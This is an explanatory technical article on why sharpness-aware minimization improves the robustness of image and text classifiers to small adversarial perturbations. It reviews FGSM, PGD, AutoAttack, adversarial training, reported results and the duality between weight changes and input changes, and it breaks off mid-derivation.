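# Adversarial robustness from sharpness-aware minimization without adversarial training

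## Sharpness-aware minimization, adversarial attacks and adversarial training

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a method for training neural networks. A network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Ordinary training adjusts the weights until the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's predictions are, is low on the training data. SAM also requires the loss to stay low when the weights move a short distance in the direction that increases it most. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced SAM in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* to improve accuracy on ordinary test data. Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) reported in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* that image classifiers trained with SAM also made fewer mistakes on adversarial examples, which are images that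 an attacker has altered very slightly to cause a mistake.

The usual defence against such images is adversarial training, which, unlike SAM, trains the network on altered images. It protects the network much better than SAM does, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images and takes far more computing time.

### Flat minima and the SAM update

Let w stand for all the weights together and L(w) for the average loss on the training data. Standard training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a relative of it such as Adam. At each step the algorithm takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of the batch's loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a little way against that gradient. A large network has many settings of the weights that fit the training data almost perfectly, and some of them do much better on new data than others. A long line of research connects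 the better ones with flatness, meaning that the loss changes little when the weights change. The opposite of flatness is sharpness, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, write as the largest rise in loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

$$\max_{\|e\|_2 \le \rho} L(w+e) - L(w)$$

Adding the loss itself to this quantity and minimising the sum gives the SAM objective:

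$$\min_w \; \max_{\|e\|_2 \le \rho} L(w+e)$$

(Foret and colleagues also include a standard penalty on the size of the weights.) The perturbation e is one long vector with an entry for every weight, and the weight radius ρ limits the length of the whole vector. Foret and colleagues found ρ = 0.05 to be a good default. Spread evenly over a network with ten million weights, a perturbation of that length changes each weight by only about 0.000016.

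Finding the true worst perturbation of a real network would be far too expensive, so SAM uses an estimate. Close to w, the loss rises fastest along its gradient, and the best guess at the worst perturbation is therefore the gradient rescaled to length ρ. For a batch B and a learning rate η, one update has two steps:

$$\hat e = \rho \, \frac{\nabla L_B(w)}{\|\nabla L_B(w)\|_2}, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L_B(w + \hat e)$$

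The first step of a SAM update moves the weights to a nearby point where the loss is higher. The second computes the gradient at that point but applies it to the original weights. Each step needs one pass of backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, so a SAM update takes about as much computation as two ordinary ones. To keep the comparison fair, Foret and colleagues allowed standard training up to twice as many passes over the data.

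A one-step estimate of sharpness can be poor. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared one step of climbing with a hundred, and in the worst case the hundred steps found a sharpness about ten times higher. But when they trained networks with ten climbing steps instead of one, test error did not noticeably improve.

SAM computes one climb, ê, from the average loss of a batch and evaluates every example in the batch at the same perturbed weights. When several processors split a batch, each usually computes its own climb from its share. Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025) recount in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise* that a climb computed from the entire training set brings little or no gain in accuracy, and that the gain grows as fewer examples share a climb. They attribute this to the noisier gradients of small groups, because climbing along a noisy gradient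 acts as an extra penalty on disagreement between individual examples' gradients. In a large group the noise cancels out, which removes most of the penalty.

SAM improves accuracy on ordinary test data, as its designers intended. Foret and colleagues used it to cut one network's test error from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They also measured the curvature of the loss in another network. At the end of training, the largest curvature was about 24 with standard training and 1.0 with SAM, so SAM does find flatter minima, at least by that measure.

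It is less clear whether flatness is the reason for the better accuracy. In many networks, multiplying the weights that enter a unit by ten and dividing the weights that leave it by ten greatly changes the sharpness without changing the function. In one counterexample, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained one network with SAM on large batches and another with standard training on small batches. The SAM network reached a flatter minimum but had a higher test error on CIFAR-10, 6.80% against 6.17%.

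### Adversarial examples and attack budgets

An attacker who could change an image without limit could always change the network's prediction, for example by replacing a cat with a dog, so the definition of an adversarial example must limit the change. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a correctly classified image x as a valid image z that lies within a distance ε of x and that the network assigns to a different class. The distance ε is the attack budget, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured.

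This literature often uses two measures of the size of a change to an image. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Files store each value as one of 256 levels, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so adjacent levels differ by 1/255.

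An ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 lets the attacker change each of the 3,072 values by one level, the smallest change such a file can record. At 8/255, each value can change by up to eight levels, about 3% of its range. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. With an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, or roughly 0.5, the attacker can shift a single value by half its range or spread the change evenly, moving each value by only 2.3 levels. At 32/255, another common ℓ2 budget, an even spread moves each value by 0.6 of a level. Changing every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 443/255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a much longer perturbation than an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, despite the smaller number.

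Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such small changes can matter, starting with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker raises each value with a positive weight by ε and lowers each value with a negative weight by ε, every change raises the score. With n values and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn. For a CIFAR image and a budget of 1/255, the rise is about 12m, the same as switching a dozen values of average weight from fully dark to fully bright. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

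Clean accuracy is a network's accuracy on unmodified test images. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it still classifies correctly after a particular attack at a particular budget. This is only an upper limit on its accuracy against all attacks at that budget, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that a better one would find. Only a proof can guarantee that the network is that accurate against every attack.

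### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

The linear argument leads straight to the cheapest common attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, with the weights held fixed, and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w; x, y)\big)$$

Here y is the correct label. Taking one step is quick but crude, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM is designed to be fast, not to find the best possible perturbation.

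Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(w; x^t, y))\big)$$

The projection Π moves the image back to the nearest point inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. This is the ℓ∞ version of the attack; under an ℓ2 budget, the steps follow the gradient itself instead of its signs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard test, and its results show how much the choice of attack can matter. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, one of its CIFAR-10 networks had a robust accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

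Even PGD can make a network look much more robust than it is. Croce and Hein attribute this to PGD's fixed step size and to the loss it usually maximizes, the cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident in its answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying the network's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, without changing any predictions. Croce and Hein showed the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the output scores by a constant before the attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the defence's robustness.

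Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the network's outputs. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, needs only the network's outputs, so it still works where gradients have vanished. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had claimed, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, which is probably right. Robustness figures based only on FGSM or a few steps of PGD deserve little trust.

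### Adversarial training

Once an attack can find bad perturbations, a natural defence is to train on them. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, minimises the loss on the worst version of each training image within the budget:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L(w; x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$$

The maximum is inside the sum, so each image x_i has its own perturbation δ_i, which PGD computes from the gradient of the loss with respect to that image. The algorithm then replaces the original images with the perturbed ones and takes an ordinary training step. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of 2/255 each and limited the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm to 8/255. The theorem behind this procedure assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the loss on adversarial examples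 still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

Adversarial training with PGD is slow because every PGD step needs another pass of backpropagation. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) estimate in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* that training with ten-step PGD takes ten times as much computation as standard training, while SAM takes about twice as much. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10 with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

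Zhang and colleagues also compare the two objectives. Both methods minimise the loss at the worst point within a small ball, which surrounds each image in adversarial training and the weights in SAM. The paper's formula for SAM overstates the similarity, because it places the maximum inside the average over examples, as if each image had its own weight perturbation. The usual SAM update uses one perturbation for the whole batch. One also cannot convert ρ into ε, because ρ is a length in the space of weights, which has millions of dimensions, while ε measures changes to the 3,072 values of an image.

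SAM perturbs a network's weights during training but leaves the images clean. Yet Wei et al. and Zhang et al. both measured higher robust accuracy after SAM than after standard training. Why would training with perturbed weights make a network more robust to perturbed images?

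## Robust accuracy of SAM-trained networks at small attack budgets

An explanation has to fit the size of the effect, which varies a good deal with the network, the attack and the baseline. Most of the measurements come from one group. Wei and two colleagues published the first results at a workshop in 2023, and all three also worked on Zhang and colleagues' 2024 paper, which reports a larger set of experiments.

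Both papers mainly use PreActResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. The researchers trained it for 100 passes over the data. The learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at the 75th pass and again at the 90th. They tried weight radii from 0.1 to 0.5, two to ten times the default that Foret and colleagues recommend. Each figure is an average of three training runs, with a standard deviation between runs below half a percentage point.

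The attack budgets were small, usually 1/255 under the ℓ∞ norm and 32/255 under the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 is an eighth of what Mądry and colleagues allowed.

### Gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet

The strictest test in either paper is AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 32/255. On CIFAR-10, the network that Zhang and colleagues trained with SGD still classified 31.7% of the test images correctly under this attack. With SAM at ρ = 0.4 the figure was 51.8%. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes, robust accuracy rose from 11.4% to 25.4%. The full results, in percent, were:

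| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.5 | 31.7 | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| Adam | 93.9 | 13.9 | 76.0 | 3.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4 | 43.6 | 77.7 | 19.6 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 95.5 | 48.1 | 78.8 | 20.2 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.3 | 95.4 | 47.8 | 78.7 | 22.6 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 51.8 | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.5 | 94.5 | 58.4 | 77.8 | 30.1 |

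On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with more classes, robust accuracy was 2.5% with SGD and 10.4% with SAM at ρ = 0.5. This is a fourfold increase, but the SAM network still misclassified about nine in ten images under attack.

Better clean accuracy explains almost none of SAM's gain in robust accuracy. A network cannot be robust on an image it already gets wrong, so raising clean accuracy could also raise robust accuracy. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy removes most of that effect, since it gives the share of correctly classified images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. On CIFAR-10, this share rose from 34% with SGD to 55% with SAM at ρ = 0.4. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 15% to 32%, and on Tiny ImageNet, with ρ = 0.5, from 4% to 18%.

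Zhang and colleagues also tested the CIFAR networks against several other attacks, including StAdv, which distorts an image slightly by shifting its pixels instead of changing their colours. Robust accuracy under StAdv on CIFAR-10 rose from 35.2% with SGD to 54.9% with SAM at ρ = 0.4, about as large a gain as under AutoAttack. This is some evidence that SAM protects against more than ℓ2- and ℓ∞-bounded perturbations.

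The gain was much smaller under Pixle, an attack that rearranges pixels and needs only the network's outputs. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.8% to 5.4% on CIFAR-100. Moving a pixel can turn a dark spot bright, so Pixle makes large changes in a few places. SAM seems to help little against such changes.

Both papers describe training every method for 100 passes over the training data, so SAM used roughly twice as much computation as SGD. Foret and colleagues gave standard training extra passes to compensate, but neither of these papers does. It seems unlikely that another 100 passes of SGD would add 20 points of robust accuracy, though neither paper tests this.

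### The effect of the weight radius

Robust accuracy rises with ρ almost throughout the table, while clean accuracy peaks at ρ = 0.2 and then declines. On CIFAR-10, SAM already gains 11.9 points of robust accuracy at the smallest radius, compared with 20.1 at ρ = 0.4. The difference between ρ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.3 is within the variation between runs.

The best radius for clean accuracy differs from the best radius for robustness. On clean CIFAR-10 images, SAM beats SGD by one point at ρ = 0.2 and by 0.2 points at ρ = 0.4, but has no advantage at ρ = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues say that SAM improves robustness without any loss of clean accuracy. That is correct relative to SGD, but choosing a large radius for robustness loses most of the clean accuracy that SAM would add at a smaller radius.

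The trade-off between robust and clean accuracy is better on CIFAR-100. Raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 5.2 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by only 0.1 points. Raising it to 0.5 adds another 4.7 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by a further 0.9 points, though it is still 1.3 points higher than with SGD.

Neither paper tested the default radius of 0.05 or any radius above 0.5 on these images. The results therefore do not show at what radius robust accuracy would stop rising, and people who use SAM at its default setting to improve ordinary accuracy may well see a smaller gain in robustness than any in the table.

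### SGD or Adam as the baseline

In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of SAM with a rise in AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 3.4% with Adam to 25.4% with SAM. SGD reaches 11.4%, so SAM's robust accuracy is about seven times that of Adam but only roughly double that of SGD.

SGD is the fairer baseline. SAM only changes where the gradient is computed, and a base optimiser then turns that gradient into an update. Comparing SAM with the same base optimiser alone therefore isolates the effect of perturbing the weights. Wei and colleagues describe a single set-up, with the learning rate and momentum usual for SGD, and compare SAM only with SGD. Zhang and colleagues do not name the base optimiser for their image experiments, but they kept the same basic recipe, so it was very probably SGD.

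On CIFAR-10, networks trained with Adam and SGD are within 0.6 points of each other in accuracy on clean images, but SGD is 17.8 points ahead under AutoAttack. That gain from replacing Adam with SGD is nearly as large as the gain from adding SAM to SGD. Zhang and colleagues note that Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) also found that SGD produces more robust networks than Adam.

One plausible reason is that Adam, unlike SGD, rescales the step for each weight. It divides the step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones.

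A linear classifier shows how this could hurt robustness. Suppose it has one strong input, which is +1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class, and a hundred faint inputs, which are each +0.01 for the positive class and −0.01 for the negative class. The gradient for each weight is proportional to its input. If all weights start at zero and the strong input's weight grows to 1, SGD brings each faint input's weight to 0.01, while Adam brings each to about 1. Both classifiers are always right on clean data, and a positive example scores 1.01 with SGD and 2 with Adam.

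If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the harmful direction, the SGD classifier's score falls by 2ε, because its weights add up to 2, and it takes an ε of about 0.5 to change the prediction. The Adam classifier's weights add up to 101, so an ε of about 0.02 is enough. The faint inputs hardly matter for clean accuracy, but Adam has made them very useful to an attacker. Image networks are not linear and their weights do not start at zero, so this example illustrates how the gap could arise but does not prove that it arises this way.

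### Other architectures

Zhang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison on WideResNet-28-10, a much larger convolutional network, and DeiT, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. SAM raised AutoAttack accuracy by 11.9 points on PreActResNet-18, from 31.7% to 43.6%. It raised accuracy by only 2.4 points on the WideResNet, from 39.6% to 42.0%, and by 2.9 points on DeiT, from 21.3% to 24.2%.

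The effect appears to depend heavily on the architecture, but the choice of weight radius ρ may explain some of the difference. The paper doesn't give the radius for this comparison. The PreActResNet-18 figures are identical to the earlier ones for ρ = 0.1, and if the other two networks also used that radius, the comparison tested only the weakest setting. Since ρ limits the length of the whole perturbation, the same radius moves each weight less in a WideResNet-28-10, which has about three times as many weights as a PreActResNet-18. A result for the WideResNet at ρ = 0.4 would have been useful.

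The DeiT result is weak evidence about transformers that people would use in practice, because the model's clean accuracy with SGD was only 69.2%, about 25 points below the convolutional networks.

The three networks rank differently under StAdv, where SAM gained 4.1 points on PreActResNet-18, 4.7 on the WideResNet and 8.4 on DeiT. Probably the safest conclusion from this experiment is that all six gains are positive.

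### Variants of SAM

Zhang and colleagues tested two variants of SAM on CIFAR-10. Efficient SAM (ESAM) saves time by using only part of the weights and data in its extra computations. Adaptive SAM (ASAM) scales the perturbation to the size of the weights, so that rescaling the network does not change its sharpness. At ρ = 0.4, AutoAttack accuracy was 51.8% for SAM, 51.6% for ESAM and 40.4% for ASAM. ESAM kept nearly all of SAM's gain. ASAM kept less than half of it, though its clean accuracy was higher, at 95.5% against 94.7%.

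ASAM is not necessarily worse than SAM for robustness. Because ASAM scales its perturbation, ρ = 0.4 allows a perturbation of a different size in ASAM than in SAM. ASAM's clean and robust accuracy were also both still rising at ρ = 0.5, the largest value tested, so a larger value might have done better.

The table for the variants also contains a mistake. It lists an AutoAttack accuracy of 57.8% for plain SAM at ρ = 0.3, while the paper's main CIFAR-10 table gives 47.8% for the same setting. The clean and StAdv accuracies match in both tables, so the two rows almost certainly describe the same networks. The lower figure must be the right one. These networks scored 53.5% under ordinary PGD at the same ℓ2 budget, and they are very unlikely to have scored higher under AutoAttack, which includes stronger versions of PGD. The main table's average over all seven attacks is also correct only if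 the figure is 47.8%.

SAM's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.5, given as 58.4%, appears only in the table with this mistake. It would be 6.6 points higher than at ρ = 0.4, although StAdv accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. The figure may be correct, since CIFAR-100 shows a rise of 4.7 points over the same step, but the 51.8% at ρ = 0.4 is more reliable. The paper's text is also unreliable here, since it names ESAM as the best method against StAdv, with 49.6%, although plain SAM reached 54.9% and 55.8% at the two larger radii.

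LE-SAM, a newer variant of SAM, fixes how much the loss should rise instead of how far the weights may move. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, set the radius at each step by dividing a chosen loss increase by the gradient norm, so a smaller gradient gives a larger radius, up to a cap. On CIFAR-100, LE-SAM found flatter minima than SAM, as measured by the curvature of the loss.

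Under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, LE-SAM reached 57.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 55.5% for SAM at ρ = 0.4. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 29.9% for LE-SAM and 27.5% for SAM. At an ℓ2 budget of 32/255, LE-SAM led by less than one point on both datasets. These improvements are modest compared with the difference between SAM and SGD. Wang and colleagues did not run AutoAttack.

### Image segmentation and text

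In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class, such as road, sky or tree, to every pixel rather than to the whole image. The usual score is the mean intersection over union. For each class, this is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. The results are then averaged over the classes.

Zhang and colleagues trained segmentation networks on two datasets and attacked them with ten steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. On the Stanford background dataset, the score under attack was 57.3 with SGD and between 57.8 and 58.7 with SAM, depending on SAM's radius. On VOC2012, it was 37.7 with SGD and 40.4 with SAM at its best radius. SAM raised scores on clean images by similar amounts, from 64.0 to as much as 64.8 on Stanford background and from 66.9 to as much as 68.6 on VOC2012.

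The paper calls SAM's robustness on these tasks "notably better", though the gains are only one to three points. They may be small partly because the radii, at 0.01 to 0.05, were far smaller than in the classification experiments. Within this range, a larger radius did not reliably help. On the Stanford collection, the best score under the ℓ∞ attack came at a radius of 0.02.

Text needs a different kind of attack, because a word cannot change by 1/255. Zhang and colleagues used two attacks that search for replacement words that change the classifier's output. PSO searches with particle swarm optimisation, and IGA uses a genetic algorithm. They tested these attacks on DistilBERT, a small language model, fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They fine-tuned it once with AdamW, a common version of Adam, and once with SAM on top of AdamW at ρ = 0.05. This comparison is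 cleaner than the one between SAM and Adam on images because both versions use the same base optimiser.

SAM lowered the success rate of the PSO attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and that of the IGA attack from 84.1% to 74.5%. Clean accuracy changed little, from 84.4% to 84.6%. If the success rates count only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, as they normally do, robust accuracy rose from about 65% to 70% under PSO and from about 13% to 22% under IGA.

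This result is perhaps most interesting because it appeared at SAM's default radius and against an attack unrelated to small shifts in pixel values. But it comes from one model on one small collection of reviews, and the paper does not report how much results varied between runs.

### Common corruptions

CIFAR-10-C is a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with corruptions that are not designed to fool a network, such as noise, blur, fog and compression. Zhang and colleagues found that plain SAM did slightly worse on it than SGD. Accuracy averaged over nine corruptions was 34.9% for SGD and 32.6% for SAM at ρ = 0.3. SAM was also below SGD at the other three radii, with averages between 32.0% and 33.9%. ASAM and ESAM did better than SGD, at 36.7% and 36.3%.

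*Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty* (2025) compares networks trained with SGD to networks trained with SAM under several curricula, which are schedules that decide when the network sees easy and difficult examples. The SAM-trained networks were more accurate on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C under every curriculum. The best ResNet-18 accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 76.0%.

That is more than twice any average in Zhang and colleagues' test, even though they used only corruptions of medium severity. Strangely, an adversarially trained network with 84.5% clean accuracy also scored just 16.1% in their test on images with altered brightness, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Something was probably wrong with how the images were prepared. The test also used only 1,000 random examples, so a two-point gap between SAM and SGD could be partly chance. On balance, the 2025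 results deserve more weight, and there is no good reason to think that SAM makes networks more fragile to ordinary image corruptions.

### Conflicting PGD figures and independent measurements

The two papers by the original group report different results for one of their main tests, a ten-step PGD attack on PreActResNet-18 with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255 on CIFAR-10. Wei and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 51.7% for SGD and 64.4% for SAM at ρ = 0.4, a gain of 12.7 points. Zhang and colleagues reported 41.5% and 58.6%, a gain of 17.1 points.

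The ℓ2 results probably differ because the attack changed. If the second set of networks had been much weaker, their accuracy should also have been lower under the ℓ∞ attack, but at a budget of 1/255 the papers report similar figures, with 39.6% and 37.9% for SGD and 56.1% and 56.4% for SAM. A different step size in the ℓ2 attack is an obvious candidate. Wang and colleagues point out that neither paper stated the step size it used for testing.

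Wang and colleagues remeasured SAM at ρ = 0.4 using the attack settings from the original group's published code. Under the ℓ2 attack they obtained 64.3% on CIFAR-10 and 36.3% on CIFAR-100, almost exactly matching the workshop paper's 64.4% and 36.2% but higher than the 2024 paper's 58.6% and 31.8%. They did not test a network trained with SGD, so they confirmed how robust SAM networks are under this attack but not how much more robust they are than SGD networks.

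An attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, so if the networks were equally good, the lower figures from 2024 are more accurate. SAM also compares better with SGD in those figures, because the stronger attack lowered the SGD network's accuracy by 10 points and the SAM network's by only 6.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) provide a fully independent comparison of SAM with SGD in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with 100 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. Robust accuracy was 66.5% with SGD and 79.1% with SAM at ρ = 0.3, a gain of 12.6 points. Zhang and colleagues had found a gain of 13.3 points, from 37.9% to 51.2%, at the same budget and radius on PreActResNet-18, a shallower network.

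Robust accuracy is much higher in Crawford and colleagues' experiment, probably because their attack was targeted. It pushed each image towards one particular wrong class, which is harder than pushing it towards whichever wrong class is nearest. The improvement from SAM was nearly the same, however, despite the different network, research group and version of PGD. Crawford and colleagues accept that SAM makes networks more robust to small perturbations, but dispute Zhang and colleagues' explanation that SAM teaches them more robust features.

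## How a change in the weights can stand in for a change in the input

Zhang and colleagues begin their explanation of SAM's robustness with a single layer. Many layers multiply their input by a matrix of weights, so changing either one changes the product. A network that tolerates changes to its weights might therefore also tolerate changes to its input. Zhang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not work out when it holds. In a fully connected layer, where every output has its own weight for every input, a weight change can exactly reproduce the effect of any input change on a single example. The match is less exact for SAM, which perturbs the weights once for a whole batch, and for the convolutional networks used in most of the experiments.

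### One layer and one example

A linear layer takes an input vector x and computes z = Wx, where W is a matrix of weights. Adding d to the input or D to the weights gives:

$$W(x+d) = Wx + Wd, \qquad (W+D)\,x = Wx + Dx$$

If no connection bypasses the layer, everything after it depends on x only through z. The two changes then have the same effect on the network's output whenever Dx = Wd. For any d, the following weight change meets that condition:

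$$D = \frac{(Wd)\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}$$

Multiplying D by x gives Wd, because xᵀx equals ‖x‖². Every row of D is a multiple of x, so D has rank one. SAM measures the size of a weight change by treating all its entries as one long vector, and by that measure D has size ‖Wd‖/‖x‖. No smaller weight change could shift the output by Wd, since a matrix of size s can shift it by at most s‖x‖.

Suppose W multiplies the first input by 1 and the second by 2, and let x = (3, 4), so that z = (3, 8). The input change d = (0, 0.1) raises the second output by 0.2. The formula gives

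$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.024 & 0.032 \end{pmatrix}$$

This also raises the second output by 0.2, since 0.024 × 3 + 0.032 × 4 = 0.2. The size of D is only 0.04. A small weight change is enough because it multiplies a fairly large input.

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, used this substitution in a proof. Feng, Zhang and Tu (2022), in *Activity-weight duality in feed forward neural networks reveals two co-determinants for generalization*, named it and used it to study accuracy on new data. They paired each test image with the nearest training image of the same class, took their difference as d, and computed the matching D. The loss on the test image then equals the loss on the training image at slightly different weights, so the shape of the training loss around the solution determines how well the network does on new images.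 Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, applied the same formula to the noise in SGD.

The formula shows that a weight change can have exactly the same effect as an attack on an example, so how moderate the change is depends on its size and direction. This casts doubt on one part of Zhang and colleagues' intuition, that SAM's perturbation is "relatively more moderate" than that of adversarial training because it leaves the images unchanged.

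The following rough calculation does not come from any of these papers. A CIFAR image with typical values around 0.5 has a Euclidean length of about 28. If the first layer is fully connected and stretches no vector by more than a factor of 2.3, roughly the figure that Ma and Ying measured in one of their networks, a weight change of at most 0.010 can reproduce any attack on that image with an ℓ2 norm of at most 32/255. SAM at ρ = 0.4 allows a weight change about forty times as large. The comparison depends on the image and the layer, and it covers only one image at a time.

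### One weight change for a whole batch

Because SAM shares one weight change across the batch, the effect of that change on the other examples also matters.

A second example, x' = (4, −3), has the same length as x. Adding d to x' still raises the second output by 0.2, but adding D to the weights does not change the output for x', because 0.024 × 4 − 0.032 × 3 = 0. In general, D shifts the output for x' by Wd multiplied by (x·x')/‖x‖². A weight change built for one image therefore has a similar effect on images that resemble it, no effect on images perpendicular to it, and the opposite effect on images that point the other way.

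SAM's weight change for a fully connected layer is a sum of rank-one matrices, one for each example in the batch, rescaled to fit within the radius. How much it shifts each example's output depends on how the examples overlap. Suppose a batch has n inputs of equal length, all perpendicular to each other, with equally large gradients. Then each example's output shifts by only 1/√n as much as it would under a weight change of the same size computed for that example alone, or a tenth as much in a batch of 100. Real images overlap a good deal, so the reduction may be smaller, but similar images can also have gradients that point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

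Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting*, discuss a version of SAM that is closer to adversarial training. It gives every example its own worst weight change:

$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|e_i\|_2 \le \rho} L_i(w+e_i)$$

Here L_i is the loss on example i. The per-example sharpness is always at least as high as the shared one, because each example could use the shared perturbation if no other raised its loss more. The drawback is that a batch of N examples needs 2N forward and 2N backward passes, with a separate perturbed copy of the network for each example.

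Zhou and colleagues' less computationally demanding method, δ-SAM, still applies one shared perturbation, but computes it from a reweighted batch. It uses three extra forward passes with random noise on the weights to estimate how quickly each example's gradient changes, and gives more influence to examples whose gradients change faster. Under a simplifying assumption about the curvature, the resulting update points in roughly the same direction as the per-example update. On language tasks, δ-SAM gave better results than SAM with about 18% more computation. Those tasks measured ordinary performance, so the results do not show whether per-example perturbations would make a network more robust to attacks. Training a small image network with true per-example perturbations and then attacking it would directly test the duality.

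One exact equivalence does hold for many examples at once. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, consider the features φ(x) that one layer passes to the next. For any square matrix A of the right size,

$$W\big(\varphi(x) + A\varphi(x)\big) = (W + WA)\,\varphi(x)$$

Adding Aφ(x) to the features therefore has the same effect as adding WA to the next layer's weights, for every example. If the features are the image itself and A is 0.01 times the identity matrix, making every image 1% brighter has the same effect as making every weight in the next layer 1% larger. Choosing A = dxᵀ/‖x‖² gives the rank-one change D again.

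The identity covers a whole dataset because it restricts the input changes. The same matrix produces all of them, so the change to one image partly determines the change to any image that overlaps with it. An attacker can instead choose the best perturbation for each image separately.

Petzka and colleagues also average over random matrices to connect robustness of the features to relative flatness, a measure that combines curvature with the size of the weights. An attacker looks for the worst case, which can raise the loss far more than the average case. If the loss curves upwards in only one of an image's 3,072 dimensions, a step in a random direction raises it on average by only 1/3,072 as much as a step of the same length in that dimension.

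### The margin of a linear classifier

Even with a separate perturbation for each example, resistance to weight changes differs from resistance to input changes. A linear classifier, which predicts a class from the sign of w·x, shows the difference. Its margin t(w·x), where the correct label t is +1 or −1, is positive when the prediction is right.

Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, work out SAM's perturbation for one example. It moves the weights by ρ in the direction of −tx, which lowers the margin by ρ‖x‖₂. The worst input change lowers the margin by ε times the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖_*. Under an ℓ2 budget the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w, and under an ℓ∞ budget it is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The worst-case margins are:

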